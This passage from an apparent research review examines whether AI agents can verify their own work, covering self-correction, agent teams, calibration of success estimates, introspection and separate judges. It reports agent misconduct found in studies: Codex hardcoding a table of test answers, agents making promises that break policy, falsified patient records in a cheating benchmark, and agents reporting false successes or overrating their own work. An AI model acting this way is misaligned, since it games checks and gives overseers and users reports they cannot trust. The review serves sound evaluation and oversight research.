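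| Success in any of three separate attempts | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Three rounds with test feedback | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Human guidance during the run | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Human plan and guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% |

The gains from self-correction were large, although the paper's abstract describes them as marginal. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the self-correction loop solved four more of the 20 tasks than three separate attempts did, and with Claude Opus 4.6 it solved six more. This is good evidence that agents can use test feedback on long tasks, but not that they can find their own mistakes, because the feedback came from the same tests that determined whether a task was solved.

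Feng and colleagues conclude that human help works better than self-correction. A plan alone beat self-correction by 1.7 and 3.3 points, which is less than one task. A plan combined with guidance was ahead by two tasks with GPT-5.3-Codex and by just over one with Claude Opus 4.6. Human help may well be better, but 20 tasks are too few to establish it. The plan had a clearer advantage in speed. Agents with a plan averaged 11 and 15 minutes per task, compared with 27 and 44 for self-correction, though these times appear to exclude writing the plan.

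AgencyBench gives agents even more direct feedback. When a result scores below 60%, a simulated user based on Claude Sonnet 4 lists the criteria it failed and explains why. The agent revises its work, which is scored again on the same rubric. After one round of feedback, GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 28.1% to 53.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28.1% to 37.5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's stayed at 9.4%. Li and colleagues report a 300% rise for Kimi-K2-Thinking, but the percentages appear to be shares of 32 scenarios, so this would be a rise from two scenarios passed to eight. AgencyBench didn't test an extra attempt without feedback, so it's unclear how much the criticism contributed.

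### Teams with and without a supervisor

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2 and Claude Sonnet families. In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the work and checks the results before combining them. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The table shows average success rates. I calculated the approximate figures from the published relative changes.

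| Benchmark | One agent | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

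The centralized team beat the independent one on five of the six benchmarks, but it clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis, where the agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, and the orchestrator split simple jobs into unnecessary subtasks, such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

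The paper's best-known figures are that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the logs. They don't count failed tasks. Averaged over the first four benchmarks in the table, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralized teams 53.7% and independent teams 63.0%, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents.

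The independent team was also a weak baseline, because nothing selected the best output. The comparison suggests that a system should check and combine its agents' work, but it doesn't show that an orchestrator beats making several attempts and choosing between them with a good method. The runs were short too, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each model attempted only 20 tasks, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 points.

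Kim and colleagues concluded that extra agents tend to help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of tasks, and to hurt when it solves more. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested this rule on tau2-bench with small models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Their agent team had an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, one agent that used the database, and another that advised on policy, all running on the same model. Each system attempted the same 50 tasks three times in each domain. The agent team could write about four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent run.

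The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored an average of 28 points lower (95% interval: 12 to 44). In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45% and the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Using a team also made no measurable difference to the number of wrong database changes, although reducing them was the main reason to expect a benefit.

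Much of the loss may come from a flaw in this team. The orchestrator couldn't see the tool definitions, and as a result the database agent carried out only about 25% of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. A repair raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. Many runs also ended because the team ran out of tokens. When the researchers removed the token limit in three combinations, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. These results are strong evidence against adding an orchestrator without testing it, but weaker evidence against better-informed orchestrators.

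The choice of simulated customer also affected the results. In the combination that ended in a tie, the team led by 10 points when the customer was switched to the benchmark's default model.

### Missing and mistaken checks

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six expert annotators to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, then applied it to 1,642 trajectories from seven frameworks, mostly with models from the GPT-4 era. One group consists of verification failures, in which nobody checks the result or the check is incomplete or wrong. In an earlier version of the study, based on just over 200 trajectories, this group made up 21.3% of failures, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Poor specifications made up 41.8% and problems between agents 36.9%, so better checking at the end would address only part of the problem.

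*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same list to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. The difference doesn't prove that incorrect verification caused the failures, because an agent that approves a wrong answer has verified incorrectly by definition, even if the original mistake happened much earlier.

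*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting example in which several agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that act for different people and can't see each other's information. One failure it lists is "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem but nothing changes. Adding another checker wouldn't fix that unless the checker could stop or redirect the work.

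*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends checking evidence and preserving disagreements between agents. However, it examined only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the behaviour in those runs is harmless elsewhere.

### High scores for faulty work

Even a fair comparison can give the wrong answer if the tests are incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 30 programming tasks by subtracting the agent's score on hidden tests from its score on visible ones. The tasks range from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests, which the agent can run, check each feature separately, while the hidden tests check whether the features work together. Both sets follow from the written specification, so a correct program passes both.

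The evaluation covered Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and several other models. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones. Its code for joining tables and its code for grouping results each worked alone but couldn't share information.

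The gap widened with task length. For every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had larger gaps than some large ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the user wanted. That label is too strong for most of the cases, because the hidden tests are probably harder, and an agent that tries honestly but can't make the features work together will also have a gap. Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, Codex was asked to write a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An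 earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search software selected the table because its visible score was higher.

More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features cut it from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

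Researchers can catch some of these problems by inspecting the trajectory and the finished work. Zhao and colleagues found the table of answers by reading the program. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend recording the agent's code, tool calls and file access from outside its environment. In their hypothetical example, an agent's faulty test program crashes, and the grader credits the agent with finding a bug in the software under test.

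Inspecting runs is useful even when the verifier checks the state of the environment. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, an agent can pass after promising a customer something that the policy forbids, as long as it doesn't change the database. Yang and Shi had a judge read 121 successful runs by Gemini 3 Flash, and it flagged 12 for possible violations of this kind. They treat 12 as an upper limit because no person checked the judge's verdicts.

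Failed runs can also show which check might have helped. Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs and found that agents often repeated a failing command after superficial changes until they ran out of steps. A simple counter can flag this kind of loop.

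## Can an agent tell whether it has succeeded?

Most users don't have time to read whole trajectories, so they have to decide from the agent's final report whether to check its work. If the agent could reliably estimate its chance of success, a developer at the online shop could accept the patches it was sure about and test the rest. So far, the estimates that coding agents give for finished patches are much too high and barely separate good patches from bad ones. Agents estimate their success better on some other kinds of task.

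### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates of success can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match the actual success rates, so about 70% of the tasks with an estimate of 70% succeed. Discrimination means that successes get higher estimates than failures.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and solve four. Agent A estimates its chance of success at 40% every time. Agent B estimates 95% for the four tasks it solves and 85% for the six it fails.

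| | Average estimate | Actual success | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 89% | 40% | 0.53 | 1.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. To calculate it, researchers group tasks with similar estimates, find the gap between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Agent A has one group and no gap. Agent B has a gap of 5 points on four tasks and 85 points on six, so its ECE is

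0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53

AUROC measures discrimination, which here means how often a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Ties count as half, so Agent A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Agent B is badly overconfident, but its estimates are more useful than Agent A's for deciding what to check. A developer who noticed the pattern could check only the patches with estimates below 90%. They could also use past results to rescale the estimates, turning 95% into 100% and 85% into 0%. Rescaling can't help Agent A, because all its estimates are the same. Calibration matters more when a decision depends on the number itself, such as whether a patch is safe enough to release without a review.

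### Estimates before, during and after a repair

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested both qualities on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The average task required changes to 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and another instance of the same model estimated the chance of success at three stages:

- Before the work, it could read the task and explore the code.
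- During the work, it read the trajectory after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it read the task, the patch and the patched code.

The reviewing instance could open and search files but couldn't run the tests. In a separate version of the final review, the instance was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows average estimates, with AUROC in brackets. Some of the averages come from adding the published overconfidence to the actual success rate.

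| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All three models were far too optimistic at every stage in the table. They overrated failed patches more often than they underrated successful ones. Across models and methods, 62% of the estimated chances of success for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful patches were below 30%.

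A developer would have done better to ignore the estimates and use each model's average success rate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Using GPT-5.2-Codex's average of 35% for each of its patches would have scored 0.23, while the best method tested with that model scored 0.31. The same comparison gives 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro.

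The model was slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than after it, although it had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success because it was unsure what the setting was called inside the browser engine. After reading a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

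This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the difference itself is weak. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The difference went the same way for all three models but wasn't statistically significant for any. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the study was too small to measure discrimination precisely. The overconfidence, however, is much too large to result from the sample size.

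The reviewers had no access to tests, so these results may understate how well an agent with all its tools can judge its work. In normal use, a coding agent can run its patch and revise its opinion when something breaks.

### Falling confidence during a run

Estimates fell as the work progressed. The table again shows average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Actual success | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
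|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) |

Models' confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so a drop was little evidence that a run was going wrong. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. A harness that stopped runs when the estimate dropped would have stopped many that succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro may be a partial exception, since its AUROC rose to 0.64, but that figure is based on only 22 successes.

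Claude Opus 4.5 also shows how calibration can improve without any gain in discrimination. Between the first two checkpoints, its ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.19 because its estimates moved closer to the true average of 27%, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. By the last checkpoint, its estimates had become too low.

### Asking for bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates and improved calibration for all three. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. These reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

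The instruction helped in one case, a patch for the library catalogue Open Library that added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, sensible change and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the data further and found that another function would leave the new field out of the response. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

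But a model can also improve its calibration by lowering all its estimates of success. To distinguish this from real bug-finding, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for successful and failed patches. With GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 11 points for successful patches and 12 for failed ones, so the model gave lower estimates overall without getting better at spotting failures.

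Rescaling achieves the same thing more easily. The researchers applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated estimates to actual outcomes, to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews. This cut the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. If they fitted the curve to the same 100 tasks, the error would probably be higher on new ones. Rescaling also doesn't make the reviews much more useful, because with an AUROC of 0.58, the rescaled estimates must mostly be close to the average of 35%, much like Agent A's.

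With the other two models, the prompt seems to have helped the reviewer find real faults. Estimates fell more for failed patches than for successful ones, by 18 points versus 5 with Gemini 3 Pro and by 16 versus 8 with Claude Opus 4.5. But the difference between failed and successful patches wasn't statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 and 0.09). I would still use a bug-finding prompt for reviews, since the extra cost is small next to the harm of releasing a faulty patch, but I wouldn't treat the resulting estimate as a real probability.

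Agreement between models doesn't make their predictions reliable either. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction about success or failure on 87% of them, but were right in only 13% of those cases. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those.

### Do models favour their own patches?

A model might overrate a patch because it resembles what the model itself would have written. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches as well as their own.

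| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT patches | Average estimate for Gemini patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. Both may have been responding to quality rather than GPT favoring its own work, since GPT's success rate was 13 points higher on the full set of tasks. Each model was also overconfident about the other's patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence. These results don't show that another model would be a reliable reviewer, and separate judges often miss false successes too.

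### When the working agent gives the estimate

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) found better discrimination. It tested five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, on questions that often took dozens of web searches. The agent doing the work stated its confidence at every step, and its final estimate had an average AUROC of 0.85, far above any in Kaddour and colleagues' study.

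The agents were still overconfident. Their final estimates averaged 65%, with an ECE of 0.34. Like Agent B, they were much better at judging which answers were more likely to be correct than at estimating how likely each one was.

Estimates made earlier in a run were much less informative. At the halfway point, no signal that Li and colleagues tested had an average AUROC above 0.60. They think this is because agents often switch to a new line of search, so confidence in the current one does little to predict whether the final answer will be right. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, agents did this at least once in 87% of runs. At the end, confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in runs with a correct answer and 6 points below it in the others.

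How a harness can use the estimate depends on when it is made. At the end of the run, flagging every run with a confidence below 90% caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Halfway through, the same rule caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs went on to fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. Consistent with this, restarting the task after a low final estimate gave higher accuracy than making the agent reconsider during the run, for a similar number of steps.

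Three of the models also attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Because these are terminal tasks, the difference between research and technical work can't fully explain the gap between the two studies. A likely reason for the gap is that the agents could run commands and see whether they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read. But the models, tasks and prompts also differed, and nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

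A high AUROC may also reflect something simpler than self-knowledge. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that an agent can rank its runs well because it recognises easy tasks, can tell that this attempt is going well, or is near the end of the run. In recorded runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, a formula that used only the step number and output length predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three simulated environments.

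Hathidara trained the model to predict the final outcome at each step, and its expected calibration error (ECE) in ALFWorld fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and could already recognise them at the first step. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This difference matters in practice because a developer should give a task that is too hard for the agent to a person or a stronger model, but if only this attempt went wrong, another may work.

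### Newer models and the change of direction

The newest evidence on leading commercial models comes from preliminary experiments in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026). The paper mainly studies whether agents can control how long they work, but the experiments also had agents score their own results. The tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write a new version without internet access. The official score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes, so the agent had to estimate how good its program was rather than how likely it was to be completely correct.

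Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average, but overestimated their scores by about 20 points. The scores they gave themselves correlated little with the official ones, and both models gave high scores to failed runs.

In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored themselves after finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the program passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

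The simplest explanation for why Claude Opus 5 underrated its programs is that they were much better than its predecessor's, while the scores it gave them hardly changed. The predecessor, Opus 4.8, must have given its own programs about 85% on average. Opus 5's programs had an average official score of 96.8%, so rating them at 85% would have been about 12 points too low, which is close to what happened. This does not show that overconfidence is disappearing, because even if Opus 5 had given every program 100%, it would have overrated them by only about three points on average.

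The prompts also differed, so part of the change may come from their wording or timing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to print a score based on their "own sense of effort" before stopping, while the newer models answered a separate question about how well they had done.

The result shows that overconfidence isn't universal, and that a developer can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every model's estimate. Claude Opus 5 produced too few bad programs to show whether it can tell them from its good ones. The clearest failure was an attempt to rebuild PHP, a programming language. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly, but gave themselves about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

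In another *AgentTime* experiment, three models seem to have relied heavily on written evidence about time to estimate how long they had worked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how long they had taken on 23 finished tasks. With the full session available, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically within 7% of the true time. Without timestamps and other clues about time, its answers were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and those of the other two models by a factor of about 2.6, though most of the error for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came from short questions. If agents judge success in the same way, their estimates will be only as good as the test results and other evidence in the transcript.

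### Is there an internal signal to report?

An agent might still have information about its own abilities that doesn't appear in the transcript. Two papers presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 tested this on short tasks.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models have a sense of what they know by looking at their choices. It doesn't ask them how confident they are, because a model can learn from its training data what a confident or modest answer sounds like. In the paper's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model with a sense of what it knows should hand over the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test.

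Most models were somewhat more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. Ackerman measured it as the partial correlation between delegating and having been wrong, after removing the influence of clues such as the question's topic and length. The highest value across 17 models from 2024 and 2025 was 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the remaining variation.

The highest figure was nearly 0.5 when Ackerman instead used how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers. This measure is a fairer test of whether models use the signal they have, because a model can be confident and wrong. Newer models generally did better. Some of the weak results may come from a bias against delegating, since several models kept answering even when the teammate had a perfect record.

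Models also relied on misleading clues. Several delegated more often when a question asked for a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough when to delegate to score higher than both its own average and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model was told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was, and had to give a different one. To do this reliably, it had to infer its earlier answer. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Success in this game didn't predict success in the other, so judging whether it can answer a question and predicting what it will say are probably separate skills for a model.

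*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, which tests whether models can predict their own behaviour without first reasoning in writing. In one task, a model has to name the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in a reply it hasn't written yet. The models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. In another, the model predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it through. In the remaining tasks, it identifies which of five similar questions led to a given reply, and writes clues that a fresh instance of the same model can use to guess a secret word.

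Models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This suggests they have some information about themselves that other models reading the same text lack. No model was best at every task, and nearly all scored above 90% on the clue game, so that task hardly distinguishes between them.

Neither paper tested whether a model can predict success on a task with hundreds of steps. These abilities may not carry over to such tasks, because *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models struggled to predict their behaviour when it depended on a long output, such as a story.

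*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions earlier claims that models can introspect. In some experiments, models had to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict those labels just as well from the input alone. In others, models had to notice when researchers had altered their internal activity. Four open-weight models often gave the same response when only the prompt had been manipulated, so they may have been detecting that something was odd rather than that their internal activity had been altered.

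Singh and colleagues didn't re-examine the two ICLR papers, which both partly addressed this objection. Ackerman controlled for clues in the questions, and Naphade and colleagues compared each model with others that saw the same input. A model might still predict itself well by running the same computation it would use to answer, without monitoring anything. That distinction matters for theories of introspection, but a developer mainly needs to know whether the estimate predicts the outcome.

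Researchers can also look for signs of success in a model's internal activity, rather than in what it writes, by training a small classifier called a probe. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested this on agents that wrote Python, database queries and terminal commands. A probe that read the activity at each action predicted success with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. Predictions based on the probabilities the models gave to their own words had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.70. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and took no more than ten turns per task, so it isn't clear how well probes would work on longer runs.

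A model's internal signal of an error may also fail to predict the outcome. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted mistakes into chains of arithmetic and trained probes on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The probes detected the mistakes almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. When the models had to state their confidence, they gave only two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

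## Is a separate judge more reliable than the agent itself?

A separate judge can be more reliable than the agent, mainly when it has better evidence. Moving the check to a new conversation or to another model helps in some experiments but makes little difference in others.

There are four ways to separate a judge from the agent. Many systems combine several of them, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. Suppose the agent in the online shop reports that it has fixed the double charge, but it has only greyed out the "Pay" button and the server still accepts a second request.

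| Change | What the judge gets | What this could repair | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Bug report and patch, without the agent's reasoning | Attachment to the theory that the fault is in the browser | The same model may overlook the server again |
| Different model | The same text | Mistakes typical of the agent's model | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Tools | A running copy of the shop | Lack of evidence about what the server does | The judge may run the wrong test or misread the result |
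| True outcome | Payment records from after the fix | Wrong guesses about whether the fix worked | The records may miss other damage |

A fresh context or a different model changes how the judge reads the evidence, while tools and outcomes give it more to go on.

### A fresh context

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models go easier on work that appears to be their own. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated how correct each patch was. Sometimes the patch appeared in a new conversation, as text supplied by the user. Other times, the model rated the patch in the same reply that contained it, or in answer to a follow-up question.

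When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the rating was requested in a follow-up question, and 0.89 when the model gave it in the same reply as the patch. The AUROC fell mostly because the model rated failed patches higher. This bias depended on where the patch appeared in the conversation, and giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce it. Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. In a test with insecure patches, statements about who had written them typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

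A developer can avoid this bias by copying the patch into a new conversation. But developers can easily miss the bias if they test the judge only on another model's work. Claude Sonnet 4 had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they appeared in Claude's own earlier turn.

An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, given that fresh instances of GPT-5.2-Codex scored only 0.58 on that model's patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Khullar and colleagues used older public issues and had the model write each patch in one step from the relevant files, so the failed patches may have been easier to recognise. Their results are good evidence that the agent's own conversation can make a good judge less reliable. They don't suggest that a new conversation will make a poor judge good, and they don't cover runs with many turns.

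A fresh context made less difference when the reviewer had to find specific errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Each had five planted errors. Claude reviewed them either in the session that had produced them or in a new one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real.

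Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, which isn't a significant difference. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly lower than a review in a new session.

Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), presented review in a new session as a simple fix, based largely on the first of three runs. In the October reanalysis, Song excluded one of the same-session runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. When Song averaged the remaining runs, the new session no longer had a clear advantage over a single same-session review.

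The true benefit could be larger than 1.5 points. Many of the new-session reviews were in English, but the software compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some correct findings. The new-session reviewer also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh context. A fresh context is still a sensible default, because it requires little more than having the model read the work again.

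### A different model

In early work on short texts, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could recognise their own writing, and that stronger recognition went with a stronger preference for it. This suggests that a judge might favour an agent built on the same model. But this preference isn't always a bias, because a strong model's own answers may really be better.

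*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly on agent trajectories, and its current version covers models from 2026. Agents had to reach a performance target in a simulated workplace where they could cheat, for instance by changing patient records to fill a clinical trial. Four models then judged whether each agent had deliberately broken the rules. The table compares each model's verdicts on its own runs with the median verdict of the other three judges.

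| Judge | Misconduct in own runs, by own verdict | Misconduct in own runs, by other judges | Gap on own runs | Gap on other models' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0 points | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.8% | 21.2% | −2.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 59.0% | 62.8% | −3.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 43.8% | −5.0 points | −1.5 points |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were stricter than the other judges on other models' runs but more lenient on their own, so general leniency doesn't explain why they favored their own runs. It may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The differences are small, a net two, three and four runs out of about 80 per model. Letting the models vote on their own runs would have changed the final verdict in 6 of 318 cases.

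These judges were looking for misconduct, not task failure, and no person checked their verdicts. But the results suggest that self-preference is a fairly small problem when a judge reads a finished trajectory. This fits what Kaddour and colleagues found when two models reviewed each other's patches.

A different model isn't automatically a better reviewer. Song also tested reviewers from other developers, and GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, which wasn't significantly better than Claude's 28.6% in a new session. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%.

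The stronger argument for using a different model is that it may find different errors. One new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (57%), while two by Claude found 64 (43%). However, GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 57% and 43% are also the highest results for each type of pair. Across the three runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%.

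The best reviewer seemed to depend on the kind of work. On code, Claude scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 37.2%, while on tutorials GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the scoring was rough. The software could credit a review for pointing to the right line even if the review explained the error wrongly, and it counted real errors as false alarms if they hadn't been planted.

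Planted errors are also a poor test of shared blind spots, because Claude inserted them on purpose. A natural mistake may come from a false belief that a new instance of Claude would probably share. A different model might therefore help more with natural mistakes than it did here. Using a different model isn't essential, though, since PILOT scored higher than Pi with one model as both supervisor and worker.

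### Judging from the record

Reading the agent's work can be enough for a judge to catch a fault that is visible in it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge was very good at detecting when an agent had cheated on a programming task, and that hidden tests added little. If a program contains a table of expected answers where a calculation should be, a judge only has to read the code to see the cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes the tasks as single-step programming, so the judge also didn't have to follow a long run.

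Judges did much worse at detecting false successes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench and 1,879 runs from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The state of the environment showed whether each run had actually succeeded.

False success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the tau2-bench domains where only the agent had tools. In the phone company's tasks, where the customer also had tools, the share was 3%. One possible reason is that the customer can see whether the repair worked and object if it didn't. Among the AppWorld runs in which a coding agent explicitly stated its result, the share was 75.8%.

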